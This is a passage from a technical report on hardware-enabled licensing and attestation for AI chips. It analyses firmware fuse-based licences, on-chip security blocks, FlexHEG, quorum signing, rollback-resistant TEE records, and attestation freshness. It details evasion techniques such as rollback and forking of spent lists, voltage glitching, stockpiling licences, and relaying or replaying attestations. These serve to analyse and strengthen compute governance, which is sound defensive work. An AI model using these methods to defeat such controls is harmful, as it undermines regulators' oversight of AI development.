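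The biggest gap is the chips already in use, because an owner who expects trouble can decline the update. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future purchases. He also suggests asking for an attestation that the minimum firmware version set in the chip's fuses has gone up. Once it has, the chip can't return to the old, unlicensed firmware. But an owner who stops updating at a signed release with a flaw can exploit that flaw indefinitely.

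Physical attacks are a further problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common one, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature. On an unprotected device, the check can then wrongly succeed. Petrie expects such attacks to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, which is plausible, but nobody had tested the hardware for this purpose.

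### What a hundred fuses allow

A chip on weekly licences of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles would use about 260 licences in five years and burn a fuse for each. If it had 100 spare fuse bits, which is within the range of Petrie's guess, each licence would have to cover a little over 18 days, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles.

If the regulator decides to cancel just after a chip has loaded a licence, the chip can therefore run for another 18 days. Petrie would also like chips to hold several licences in memory, so that work doesn't stop while the owner waits for a new one. Each spare licence would add another 18 days. With one licence loaded and one in reserve, a company with 10,000 chips could have up to 360,000 chip-days left after the decision to cancel.

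These figures also hold only if the chip never restarts, because in this design whatever remains of a licence is lost when the power goes off. A chip that restarts every 30 days uses one licence for 18 days and a second for 12, then loses the rest of the second. At two fuses every 30 days, the 100 fuses last about four years instead of five. A chip that restarts weekly runs out of fuses in under two years. It then cannot record another licence, so it would have to stop for good or switch to requesting a new nonce-based permission from the regulator at every start.

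To keep its allowance through a power cut, a chip would need memory that it can rewrite but its owner can't, which rules out standard flash memory. Losing the allowance at power-off does help the regulator in one way, because nobody can load a chip with allowance and store it switched off for later use. Any hoard has to consist of unused licence files.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

The firmware design relies on a single check in one place. Petrie's 2025 design instead builds thousands of small "security blocks" into the chip, each of which makes its own check.

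Each block generates a 128-bit random nonce. The chip collects the nonces and sends them, probably through the owner, to an authoriser, which signs a separate licence for each. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work. This could be addition, or sending data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. A chip with even a few stopped blocks would produce faulty results, so an attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits right beside them.

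A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator needs fewer than a hundred gates. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would take 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that circuits need more room if they are to resist power measurements and voltage manipulation. If a hardened block took five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would fill 2.5% of the chip, or designers could keep to 0.5% by using 2,000 blocks. Neither option seems to make the idea impractical. The design effort might matter more than the area, since designers have to fit the blocks around circuits that already run close to their timing limits.

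The blocks contain no secrets for an attacker to find by scanning the chip, because they need only the authoriser's public key, which the manufacturer wires into the circuit. But nobody can change that key afterwards. A thief with the private key can therefore license every chip with the matching circuit for as long as the chips last, whereas in the firmware design an update can replace the regulator's public key after a theft. This is a good reason for Petrie's advice to give different batches different keys.

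In Petrie's example, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and every block needs two licences a day. That requires 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. No official could review requests at that rate, so the signing would have to be automatic, with the key in a machine that is always running. (The paper's five-year total of 36 trillion licences is ten times what these figures give, but the error only overstates the already tiny chance of a repeated nonce.)

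Each chip in the example would also send out 16 kilobytes of nonces at every renewal. Petrie acknowledges that owners of isolated data centres may worry about this, and the worry is reasonable, since an outsider can't tell random numbers from encrypted data.

Petrie mainly considers an attack by a secret project that has a billion dollars but no state backing and wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Such a project might write programs that use only the parts of the chip without blocks, so auditors would have to inspect the layout for gaps. It might also try to cut or rewire circuits with a focused ion beam, but the features on current AI chips are smaller than most of these tools can resolve, and each chip would need thousands of precise edits. Resisting an openly hostile state, which might have people inside the chip factory, is harder, and Petrie treats it as an ambition.

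### Blocks without random numbers or cryptography

Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip, so that one unexpected discovery doesn't unlock everything.

One design omits the random number generator because it is hard to verify that such a circuit produces random numbers. Its nonce is the block's ID joined to a count of the licences the block has used. Each new licence permanently changes one bit of memory, and 2,000 bits are enough for five years of daily licences. A new chip need not be short of fuses, because its designers can include as many as they like.

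Another design replaces public-key signatures with a 256-bit secret key that the block shares with the authoriser, in case quantum computers become able to break the usual signatures. But these secret keys could be stolen from the chip or from the authoriser's office. For a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, the full list of keys takes up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

One kind uses no cryptography. A trusted factory writes 10,000 secret bits into the block and gives the authoriser a copy. The nonce picks out 50 positions, and the bits at those positions are the licence. Each licence reveals up to 50 bits of the secret. Petrie assumes monthly licences and allows for 100 of them over five years, after which the owner knows at most half the secret. A forger would still have to guess about 25 bits, which have roughly 34 million possible combinations. With a one-second delay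 on each attempt, trying them all would take about a year.

The estimate holds only if the chip rarely restarts, as Petrie notes. Since the allowance returns to zero at power-on, an owner in good standing can restart a chip, ask for a new licence and learn another 50 bits. After 460 licences the owner knows about 90% of the secret. A typical nonce then requires only five unknown bits, which take at most 32 guesses. An owner who restarted the chip once a day would reach this point in 15 months. The authoriser could limit the number of licences, but that would also stop honest owners with an unreliable power supply.

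### Building up allowance in advance

In the main 2025 design, each licence adds to the block's existing allowance, and Petrie states no upper limit. The allowance falls only when the chip does work, so a chip that is on but idle keeps all of it. An owner who foresees a cancellation can therefore build up allowance by requesting licences repeatedly beforehand.

Suppose each licence allows half a day of work and the authoriser answers every request automatically. An owner who sends a fresh set of nonces every minute for one day receives 1,440 licences for each block, enough for 720 days of work. The nonces don't prevent this, because every request is genuine and the block uses every reply exactly once.

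A cap on the allowance, enforced inside the block, would fix this. With a two-day cap, the block would still accept new licences, but its allowance would never exceed two days' work. Making each licence reset the allowance to a fixed amount, instead of adding to it, would have the same effect. Either rule works even if the authoriser loses count. If the authoriser takes two days to act, a two-day cap limits the overrun to four days.

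It is harder for the authoriser to limit the rate. A block without secrets can't sign its nonce, so the authoriser can't tell which chip the nonce came from, or whether it came from a chip at all. The authoriser can still limit the number of licences per company, but a company with 1,000 approved chips could leave 400 idle and use their share of the licences to top up the other 600 or to run 400 smuggled chips.

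Blocks that use an ID and a counter let the authoriser keep a tally for each block, but their nonces are predictable. An owner whose block has just used licence 40 knows the next 20 nonces, and could request those licences today and store the replies as files. A cap on the allowance a chip can hold wouldn't stop this, since the owner could load one file each time the allowance ran low. The authoriser would have to refuse any request whose counter is too far ahead of the number expected by that date.

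With the firmware design, the regulator can hold back new licences until the chip attests that it has used the old ones, as Petrie proposes. It is hard to decide how strictly to apply this rule, because an honest owner needs at least one spare licence to avoid interruptions, and with 100 fuses a single spare lets the chip run for another 18 days.

### Licences for particular jobs

Both of these designs allow either every job on a chip or none, so a regulator worried about one training run would have to stop everything else on the same chips. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would make the permission depend on the job.

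*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor, which later papers call the guarantee processor. All data going in or out passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt or block it. The processor could let ordinary work through and require a licence only for training runs above a certain size. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, an authority might grant such a licence after the developer passes an audit, or sign its approval of one specific run.

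Approval of a specific run comes closest to a single-use permission to train a model, if the approval names the chips and those chips record that the run has taken place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates job-by-job approval as medium feasibility and two to five years away. It also notes that the approver may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms, which developers guard closely.

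FlexHEG also has a slower form of expiry, in which the guarantee processor could stop the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update about every three months. These updates would keep security fixes and rules current. The authority could shorten the interval in an emergency, but the change would reach a chip only with its next update, which might be nearly three months away.

When a licence runs out, the chip could fall back to a "baseline ruleset" instead of stopping completely. This is a short list of things it may always do, such as working in a small cluster or running a model that the authorities have signed as safe. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares this to a bill of rights. If the list covered the most popular models, most chips that only run models would never need a licence, and owners would apply for one mainly to develop new models. But because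 the permissions are permanent, the authority can't force anyone to update the list, so it can't reliably close a loophole or withdraw a model that later proves dangerous.

Ansari writes that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker has to defeat only that one processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following their majority vote, though they admit that more processors might mean more ways for a single bad one to sabotage the chip.

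Licences can also enforce reporting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which chips would regularly send certificates of the work they have done, and would lose some of their functions if confirmation of receipt did not arrive in time. An owner who suppressed a certificate would therefore lose computing power.

The per-chip budgets in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* are a simpler quota, counted in arithmetic operations. A national regulator or treaty body could renew them automatically in normal times and refuse if, for example, a chip moved to a prohibited country. The paper names task splitting as a weakness of limits on individual chips. If each chip may perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations, a company with more than 100,000 chips could train a model using over 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that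 a model poses systemic risk, without any chip exceeding its budget. Per-chip budgets do limit a company's total computing, but the regulator has to consider all of the company's licences together to judge what it could train.

### Who holds the signing key

In the firmware design, a thief would gain more from the manufacturer's key than from the regulator's, because the manufacturer's key can sign new firmware that doesn't require licences at all. Petrie notes that an employee of the manufacturer could also insert a back door into an official release without stealing the key. In a 2025 paper, Petrie adds that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, nobody could renew licences and all the chips would stop permanently. The remedy is to keep encrypted backups in several places, though each backup gives a thief another target.

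Quorum signing divides the power among several parties. Each of n parties has its own key, and the chip accepts a licence only if at least k of them have signed it. Petrie gives two-thirds as an example, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers licences that need the signature of any one government, a majority, or all of them. The choice determines how many keys a thief must steal and how many governments must refuse before chips stop. With five governments, it works out like this:

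| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Refusals that block renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 1 | 5 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |
| All five | 5 | 1 |

Any step that makes licences harder to forge also makes chips easier to shut down. If all five governments must sign, any one of them can stop every chip by withholding its signature, perhaps during a dispute about something else. A company needs only one friendly government to keep its chips running if a single signature is enough, even after the other four have decided to cancel its licence. Requiring three signatures is the only threshold that treats the two risks equally, because it takes three governments either to grant a licence or to block one.

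The quorum also has to cover firmware updates. If the manufacturer alone can sign an update, it can make the chip stop counting signatures, however well five governments guard their keys. Petrie and colleagues therefore require a quorum for every update of the guarantee processor. No such system exists for AI. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative and lists basic unanswered questions, including what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. In the million-chip example, each signatory would also have to answer 23,000 requests a second, or have a machine automatically sign every request from approved companies.

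### When a lawful owner loses contact

With security blocks, licences that last for days would let a lawful owner keep chips running through a network failure, but not after a power cut. The allowance starts at zero when the power returns, and the chip then needs a reply to a new nonce, which the owner can't fetch in advance. If a storm takes out both the electricity and the network, the chips stay off until somebody restores a connection or carries the nonces out on a disk. The firmware design makes recovery easier because the chip can load a licence from its own memory, but those stored licences also lengthen the overrun.

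Small error rates also add up. A cluster of 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would make 20 million renewals a day. If one renewal in a billion failed, a block would stop about every 50 days and might spoil the results of a long training run.

Letting unlicensed chips do a little work would soften the effect of lacking a licence. In RAND's version, according to Ansari, a chip falls back to 1% of its performance, and RAND notes the similarity to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme for unlocking processor features. At 1%, a hospital might keep a small model running slowly, but a company with 100,000 unlicensed chips would still have the equivalent of 1,000 chips at full performance. FlexHEG's baseline ruleset avoids that problem by limiting cluster size, provided the guarantee processor can accurately count the connected chips.

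### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips these designs would have to modify, opposes the idea. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. Congress was then considering the Chip Security Act, a bill on location checks for exported chips. Reber argued that a control built into hardware is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states would exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in access for officials, in which researchers soon found weaknesses. He accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the user controls them.

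Proponents reply that their designs are not back doors. CNAS says licensing does not require secretly monitoring users or building insecure access into the hardware. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole FlexHEG design for outside audit, and their chips would never send information without the owner's permission.

That answers the charge of secrecy, but Reber's objection also applies to open controls. These designs have no "off" message, so a hacker who steals the signing key can switch forbidden chips on but can't switch anyone's chips off. To do that, the hacker would have to take down the signing service or destroy the keys, and the chips would stop only as their allowances ran out. An attack on the signing service could still halt a great many lawful users within days, a risk they don't face today. Each security block also adds a circuit that might have a fault.

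The harder objection is that the issuer can stop any chip by not renewing its licence. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to remote disablement, ahead of any technical one. Control would lie with the few states that produce advanced chips, chiefly the United States, and many importing countries would refuse to accept that. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, can't shut down reactors remotely. The FlexHEG designers concede that whoever sets the rules for the chips could exert great power over their use very cheaply. They propose quorum signing and baseline rights as remedies, but both would make it harder for the regulator to stop a dangerous project quickly.

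Commercial incentives might matter more than the arguments. Petrie suggests that manufacturers could accept licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. In December 2024, another report from CNAS (2024) proposed a related bargain, to exempt exported hardware from new restrictions if it has a defined set of security features. This gives Nvidia a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't give foreign buyers a reason to prefer a chip whose licence another government can let expire if an unrestricted chip of similar quality is on sale.

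### How close the designs are to working hardware

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware. A mechanism is "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if nobody has a clear route to building it.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Metering work on the chip | Requires R&D |
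| FlexHEG reports on how a chip was used | Requires R&D |
| Licences checked through attestation | Near-term on existing commercial TEEs; requires R&D against strong attackers |
| Several parties signing before a training run starts | Speculative |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Compute licensing enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |

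These ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature. Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings still contrast with early optimism such as Petrie's 2024 estimate that a firmware proof of concept might take three months and a sturdier version six months.

In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported work on a FlexHEG demonstration built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. Such measurements can help to show what kind of work a chip is doing, and they are hard to fake without physical changes. The measurements don't test whether a licence circuit would withstand a determined owner's attempts to bypass it.

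Even a finished design would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began in late 2026, this period would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. Until then, only firmware licences could reach most of the world's AI chips, and these are limited by the chips' few spare fuses and depend on owners agreeing to install the update.

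## Laboratory work on records that cannot be wound back

Since at least 2011, computer scientists have been building and timing records of use that a machine's owner can't wind back, on PCs and servers rather than AI chips. The problem is much the same as with chip licences. A program runs inside a TEE on a machine whose owner may want to cheat, and it has to keep some data after the power goes off.

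A TEE usually keeps its long-term records on the owner's ordinary disk. Before saving each record, the TEE encrypts it and adds a cryptographic seal, using a key the owner can't get. The owner therefore can't read or change the record, but can still roll it back, because an old copy of the file also has an intact seal. Putting a date or serial number in the file doesn't help, because the TEE would have to compare it with the latest one, which it loses when the power goes off.

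### Spending the same permission twice

Suppose a TEE keeps a spent list and a company holds permission number 7, which is good for one job.

1. The TEE seals its spent list, which is still empty, and saves it to disk. The company copies the file.
2. The company presents permission 7. The TEE finds that the signature is valid and that 7 is not on the list, so it adds 7, saves the new list and runs the job.
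3. The company cuts the power, which erases the TEE's working memory.
4. The company replaces the new file with the copy it made in step 1 and switches the machine on.
5. The TEE loads the old list, confirms that the seal is its own, and finds the list empty. The company presents permission 7 again and the TEE accepts it.

Step 3 is essential because, while the TEE is running, it can keep a fingerprint of the latest file in memory and notice a swap. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that after a restart, the program can't distinguish this attack from an ordinary crash. In the paper's example, a program blocks an account after ten password guesses, but the program's owner gets unlimited guesses by winding back the count. The paper also points out a simpler mistake. If the program checks the password before forcing the new count onto the disk, the owner can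 crash the machine in between and get uncounted guesses without touching any file.

The company could also leave the record alone and start two copies of the program from the same file. *CHIMERA* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the sealing key can be available to every copy of the same program. Both copies can then open the empty list, and each accepts permission 7 once. This is called forking, because one history splits into two, each of which looks correct on its own. Third, the company could reinstall an old version of the program that has a known flaw. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) treats this as a separate attack on small connected devices.

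### Counters and how fast they wear out

The standard defence is a monotonic hardware counter that the owner can't rewrite. The TEE raises the counter at each use and includes the new value in the sealed record. In the example, the empty list would carry the value 4 and the updated list would carry 5. If the company put the old list back, the counter would still read 5, so the TEE would reject the list.

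A counter can also stop a second copy of the program, but only if every copy raises it before each use and checks the result. If both copies last read the counter as 4, the first raises it to 5. The second then gets 6 instead of 5 and stops. A copy that checks the counter only when it starts wouldn't detect the other copy. Copies on different machines have different counters, so the permission also has to specify its machine.

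*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) reports timings for three brands of Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many PCs. Raising a counter took between 30 and 68 milliseconds, but one brand allowed this only once every 3.55 seconds and another only once every 4.12 seconds. Writes to the TPM's rewritable memory took 34 to 82 milliseconds and had no such rate limit, but manufacturers expected the memory to survive only about 100,000 of them.

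Intel's SGX, an early TEE for ordinary processors, had its own counters on some models. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured 60 milliseconds per update on Windows. With that delay simulated, a Linux server managed about 12 operations a second. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reached 13 a second with the real counters, and *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) gives a maximum of 20 a second. *CRISP* (2024) calls the SGX counters impractical and prefers a protected area found in common flash memory chips, which is faster than the other off-the-shelf options and lasts much longer.

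These delays are a serious problem for a database that records every transaction, but hardly matter for a chip licence that lasts a week. Wear depends on how often the device writes. With 100,000 writes available, it works out like this:

| One write every | Memory lasts |
|---|---|
| Second | 28 hours |
| Minute | 69 days |
| Hour | 11 years |
| Day | 274 years |

A fuse protects better than a rewritable counter because nothing in normal operation can restore a blown fuse, while the counter relies on the circuit around it to block lower numbers. But Petrie guesses that existing chips have tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits, roughly a thousandth of what a TPM's memory allows.

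### What happens when the power fails

A device can't update its record and do the work at the same instant, so the power can always fail between the two steps. If the device records the use first, the owner may lose the permission without getting the work. If it does the work first, the owner may get the work and keep the permission.

Either order would rarely affect an honest owner. But if the device did the work before recording it, a dishonest owner could unplug it at the end of every job, just before the record changed. The device can't distinguish an accident from an attack, so any rule that restores a lost use to an honest owner would also restore it to a dishonest one. The device therefore has to record first, and honest owners have to accept the occasional lost use.

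Designers face the same choice over whether to raise the counter or save the sealed file first, and Liu and colleagues find both orders in existing systems. If the program raises the counter first and the machine crashes before the file is saved, the counter reads 5 while the newest file on disk is numbered 4. The program then rejects every file the owner can offer and, as Parno and colleagues point out, never runs again. If the program saves the file first, a crash before the counter is raised leaves the counter matching the old file, so the owner can wind the record back by one step.

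Suppose honest owners run 100,000 chips on weekly licences, with a gap of 100 milliseconds between recording a licence and starting work. If each chip crashes once a month at a random moment, the chance that a given crash falls in the gap is about one in six million. The owners would then lose about one licence every five years across all 100,000 chips, and a regulator could replace it by hand.

The bigger loss is the unused part of a licence, which a power cut wipes out in Petrie's firmware design. A chip could avoid most of this loss by deducting time in slices from an allowance in protected memory. It would subtract one hour, work for an hour, then subtract the next. The owner would lose at most an hour in a power cut, and would never gain anything by pulling the plug. One-minute slices would make the losses trivial, but memory as durable as a TPM's would wear out in ten weeks, compared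 with 11 years for hourly slices.

### Work that can safely be repeated

Memoir avoids the dilemma by letting the owner repeat the interrupted job, but only that exact job. It ran on a single PC with a TPM. In place of a counter, the TPM's protected memory stores a 20-byte fingerprint of every request the program has ever handled. Each new request r changes the fingerprint H by this rule:

H<sub>n</sub> = Hash(H<sub>n−1</sub> followed by r<sub>n</sub>)

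The untrusted part of the system first saves the request to disk. The protected program then updates the fingerprint and carries out the request. If the machine crashes before the new state reaches the disk, the owner supplies the previous state and the last request. The program hashes them together and compares the result with the fingerprint in the TPM. If they match, it runs the request again. If the owner substitutes a different request, the hash won't match and the program refuses to run it.

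Repeating the job gives the owner nothing new if the program is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. The program can use random numbers if they come from a stored seed, which makes them repeat too. The fingerprint has to change before the work starts. Otherwise, an attacker who knew that wrong passwords take longer to process could submit a guess, wait slightly longer than a correct one would need, and cut the power if no answer had come.

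Parno and colleagues ran a program that did nothing 1,000 times. Starting it took about 50 milliseconds and encryption added 7. Protection against rollback added 76, with 43 to save the request to disk and 33 to write to the TPM. A second version normally writes to the TPM only twice each time the computer starts, and they estimate that the TPM's memory would last more than 136 years at that rate. This version saved 17 milliseconds per request but needs a backup power supply so that it can store the fingerprint before the machine goes down. They didn't build the part that would trigger this automatically at shutdown. A computer has checked their proofs that neither version allows a rollback, assuming nobody physically attacks the hardware.

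A permission to ask an AI model one question could work this way, if the model's random choices come from a stored seed and the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly. A long training run is a poor fit because it spreads its arithmetic over thousands of chips, and Memoir doesn't support programs that do several things at once. The order in which the chips' results arrive can also change the answer. With the precision that most software uses, (1 + 10<sup>16</sup>) − 10<sup>16</sup> gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, but 1 + (10<sup>16</sup> − 10<sup>16</sup>) gives 1. Engineers can force a fixed order, though this usually slows the run.

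The request also has to be complete before the work begins. In a training run that lasts months, engineers change the settings or the data in response to the results, and each change would need its own entry in the record. Developers also save checkpoints (copies of the partly trained model) so that after an interruption, such as a power cut, they can resume from the latest one instead of repeating months of training.

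A looser rule could require storing a fingerprint of each checkpoint and let the run continue only from the last one recorded. But the owner could then train for a few hours past the checkpoint, dislike the result, cut the power and try again with different data. Deducting computing time from the owner's allowance in advance would at least make every such attempt use some of it up. The run still wouldn't be single-use in Memoir's strict sense, where a repeat can only produce what the first attempt would have produced.

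### Groups of machines that remember for each other

For a busy service, even 60 milliseconds per update is too slow. Several TEEs on different machines can instead hold the latest counter value for one another. *Trust Management as a Service* reports that ROTE, a system from 2017, keeps its counters in the working memory of such a group, and that experts consider this less robust than a counter in the processor's own hardware.

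In a group of five machines, an update counts once three have stored it, and a machine that restarts requests the latest value from three machines. Any two sets of three out of five share at least one machine, so at least one reply comes from a machine that received the update. The method fails if the sets share only one machine and an attacker has wound that machine back.

Some designs therefore enlarge the group from 2f + 1 machines to 3f + 1, where f is the number of machines an attacker can wind back, and wait for 2f + 1 replies. With f = 1, they wait for replies from three of the four machines. Any two sets of three share at least two machines, and the attacker can have wound back only one of them. When Liu and colleagues compared the two sizes, the larger groups performed about 10% worse when f was small and about 20% worse at f = 20. In *TEE Is Not a Healer*, Keshavarzi, Chockler and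 Gotsman (2025) proved exact limits on how many failures of different kinds a group can tolerate when it stores simple values. Their method lets a machine recover its state without hardware counters or permanent storage.

Nimble (2023) protects cloud services, but programmers must rewrite their software to mark which data need protection. Rollbaccine, by Chu and colleagues, avoids this by working underneath the file system and copying every disk write to other machines. The program waits for the copy only when it forces data to disk so that the data will survive a crash. Other writes are copied in the background. In tests with a database, a distributed file system and a simulated web server, Rollbaccine reduced speed by at most 19%, and it handled write-heavy work 208 times faster than Nimble. A simulated mail server, which constantly forces data to disk, lost 71% of its throughput. A list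 of spent authorisations needs the same forced writes, but with only one a week the delay would not matter.

Liu and colleagues' Chimera is for groups of servers that elect a leader and keep a shared log. It uses a counter only for each server's votes, which change rarely, and restores the bulky log from the other servers. If a server crashes between raising the counter and saving its vote, it moves to the election round that the counter shows and doesn't vote in that round. The server can lose a vote, but it can't vote twice or get stuck. A chip could similarly treat a licence whose status is in doubt as spent and wait for the next number.

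Researchers tested Chimera and competing systems on up to 61 cloud virtual machines running inside TDX, Intel's newer TEE. In one test, they restarted 10 of 21 machines, each with a 5-gigabyte log. With Chimera, a machine took 6.43 seconds to rejoin, compared with 6.15 seconds without rollback protection and 117 seconds for a machine that had to fetch everything again. At least 11 of the 21 machines had to be honest, and the TEE had to be intact on all 21. The counter was software spread over a group of machines, and each update took one round of messages. A round takes under a millisecond inside one building, but took around 40 milliseconds at the simulated long distances, which is no faster than a TPM.

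Whether any of this works depends on who owns the machines. In a cloud service, they may belong to different operators, or to one operator with no wish to cheat. But an AI company that owns the whole group can wind back a majority, or switch every machine off at once and erase counters held only in working memory. To bind the company, a regulator or another outsider would have to run enough of the machines that the company couldn't outvote it, such as three out of five. Each new permission would then need a connection to those outsiders, so the regulator could simply answer a nonce instead.

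Honest operators sometimes have good reasons to wind a system back, for instance after a faulty update. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) argues for allowing this in cloud software if the rollback is secure and leaves a trail for auditors. A spent list would have to be exempt from rollback, because restoring a backup would otherwise make used permissions valid again.

### From servers to AI chips

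These experiments show that an ordinary server can keep a record its owner can't wind back through software or by cutting the power, and that the added delay is tiny compared with a permission lasting hours or days. The tests of Memoir, Rollbaccine and Chimera all assume that the attacker can't break into the TEE. Chimera's designers also exclude attacks that use copied programs, which they think a TPM could prevent. A company that has AI chips in its own building could attempt both kinds of attack.

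These tests all used general-purpose processors, and using such a record to restrict an AI accelerator raises problems they didn't cover. If the record stays in the server, it restricts the accelerator only as long as the accelerator is locked to that server. Otherwise the owner can move the accelerator to a new server whose list of spent authorisations is empty. If each accelerator keeps its own record, a large training run depends on thousands of separate counters, and after a power cut some of them might have registered the latest slice of work while others had not. The software would then need a rule for restarting the run without blocking an honest owner or giving a dishonest one unauthorised hours.

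None of these studies measured how quickly an accelerator could write to protected memory or how soon that memory would wear out next to a hot processor, or tested whether a badly timed voltage drop could stop the write while letting the work go ahead. A fairly simple first test would be to cut the power to a modified accelerator thousands of times, at random moments around the write, and count how often it accepts a used licence or rejects an unused one.

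## Laboratory tests of replayed attestations and stolen keys

The rollback experiments all assumed an intact TEE. In 2025, university researchers showed that someone with brief access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment can extract the key that its TEE uses to sign attestations. They can then sign attestations for programs that never ran. How much an attacker can do with these forgeries depends on how carefully verifiers check genuine attestations.

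### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a server with an Nvidia H100 is running approved software. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, explain that Nvidia's protected mode works only together with a TEE on the server's main processor, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The regulator therefore needs two reports, one from the main processor and one from the AI chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same pairing on Nvidia's newer chips. Each report goes through five steps:

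1. Challenge: the regulator's verifier sends a nonce.
2. Measurement: the hardware computes a digest of the software as it loads.
3. Signature: the hardware puts the digest and the nonce in a report and signs it with an attestation key. On the H100, the attestation key derives from the chip's fused identity key, which only one security processor can read.
4. Certificate chain: the verifier checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip. For the H100, it goes through five certificates, asks online whether each is still valid, and then checks the signature on the report.
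5. Decision: the verifier compares the digest with its list of approved values and applies its own policy.

Most of Nvidia's system is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to piece it together from patents and intercepted messages. They found conflicting accounts of which processor inside the chip produces the report. A regulator would be relying on a design that outsiders can't fully inspect.

### Three ways to show that a report is fresh

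Birkholz and colleagues' reference architecture allows three methods, and each has a different weakness.

A nonce proves that the machine signed the report after the verifier sent the challenge, but not that the contents are equally new. If a server measured its software when it started on 1 March and answers a nonce on 1 June, the new signature covers a three-month-old measurement, and an attacker might have taken over the running program in April.

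With timestamps, the machine signs the current time along with the report, and the verifier rejects anything older than a set limit. The limit has to allow for clock differences and delivery time. If two clocks can differ by two minutes and delivery takes one, the limit must be at least three minutes, and anyone can reuse a report during that time. The method fails if the owner controls the clock, because an owner who sets it forward a month can collect reports today and present them later, when their timestamps are current.

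The third method uses epoch identifiers. A central distributor broadcasts a new value every few minutes, machines include the latest value in their reports, and verifiers accept only recent values. Only the distributor needs a clock, and a verifier that watches 100,000 chips doesn't have to track 100,000 nonces. But all the machines share each value and can use it repeatedly. If the value changes every ten minutes and verifiers accept the current and previous values, a report stays usable for up to 20 minutes.

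An attacker can also interfere with the broadcast. Birkholz and colleagues warn that forged values could keep every participant in one epoch forever, and that blocking the values would leave a single verifier in an old epoch. Signing the values prevents forgery and numbering them reveals gaps, but neither stops an attacker from delaying them. A verifier that receives the broadcast a day late will accept yesterday's report from a machine that an attacker took over this morning.

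### One report, two verifiers

A company can still use one fresh report to obtain two permissions. Suppose two regulators each offer a chip licence to any company whose chip attests that it has completed a certain safety test. A company runs the test once and sends the report to both regulators. If the report carries a timestamp or an epoch identifier, each regulator finds it fresh and issues a licence.

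Nonces stop this simple version because each regulator expects its own nonce. But the company can ask the chip to sign two reports on the same test, one for each nonce. Both reports are genuine, and neither regulator can tell that the other has already accepted a report on the same test. The regulators can catch this with a shared spent list that records the chip and the test. Alternatively, the chip can store a record of the tests it has already reported, but that record must be protected against rollback.

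Some reuse is deliberate. Birkholz and colleagues point out that storing and reusing reports saves resources on devices that use a large share of their energy to produce one. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) compares ways to combine attestation with encrypted web connections. It includes a design in which a stored result can be used repeatedly, so the machine proves its state only from time to time.

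### Answers from a different machine

*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a relay attack, in which a compromised machine passes the verifier's challenge to an honest machine elsewhere and returns that machine's answer. The nonce is new, the signature is real, the certificates are valid and the software is on the approved list, so the verifier sends its data to the compromised machine.

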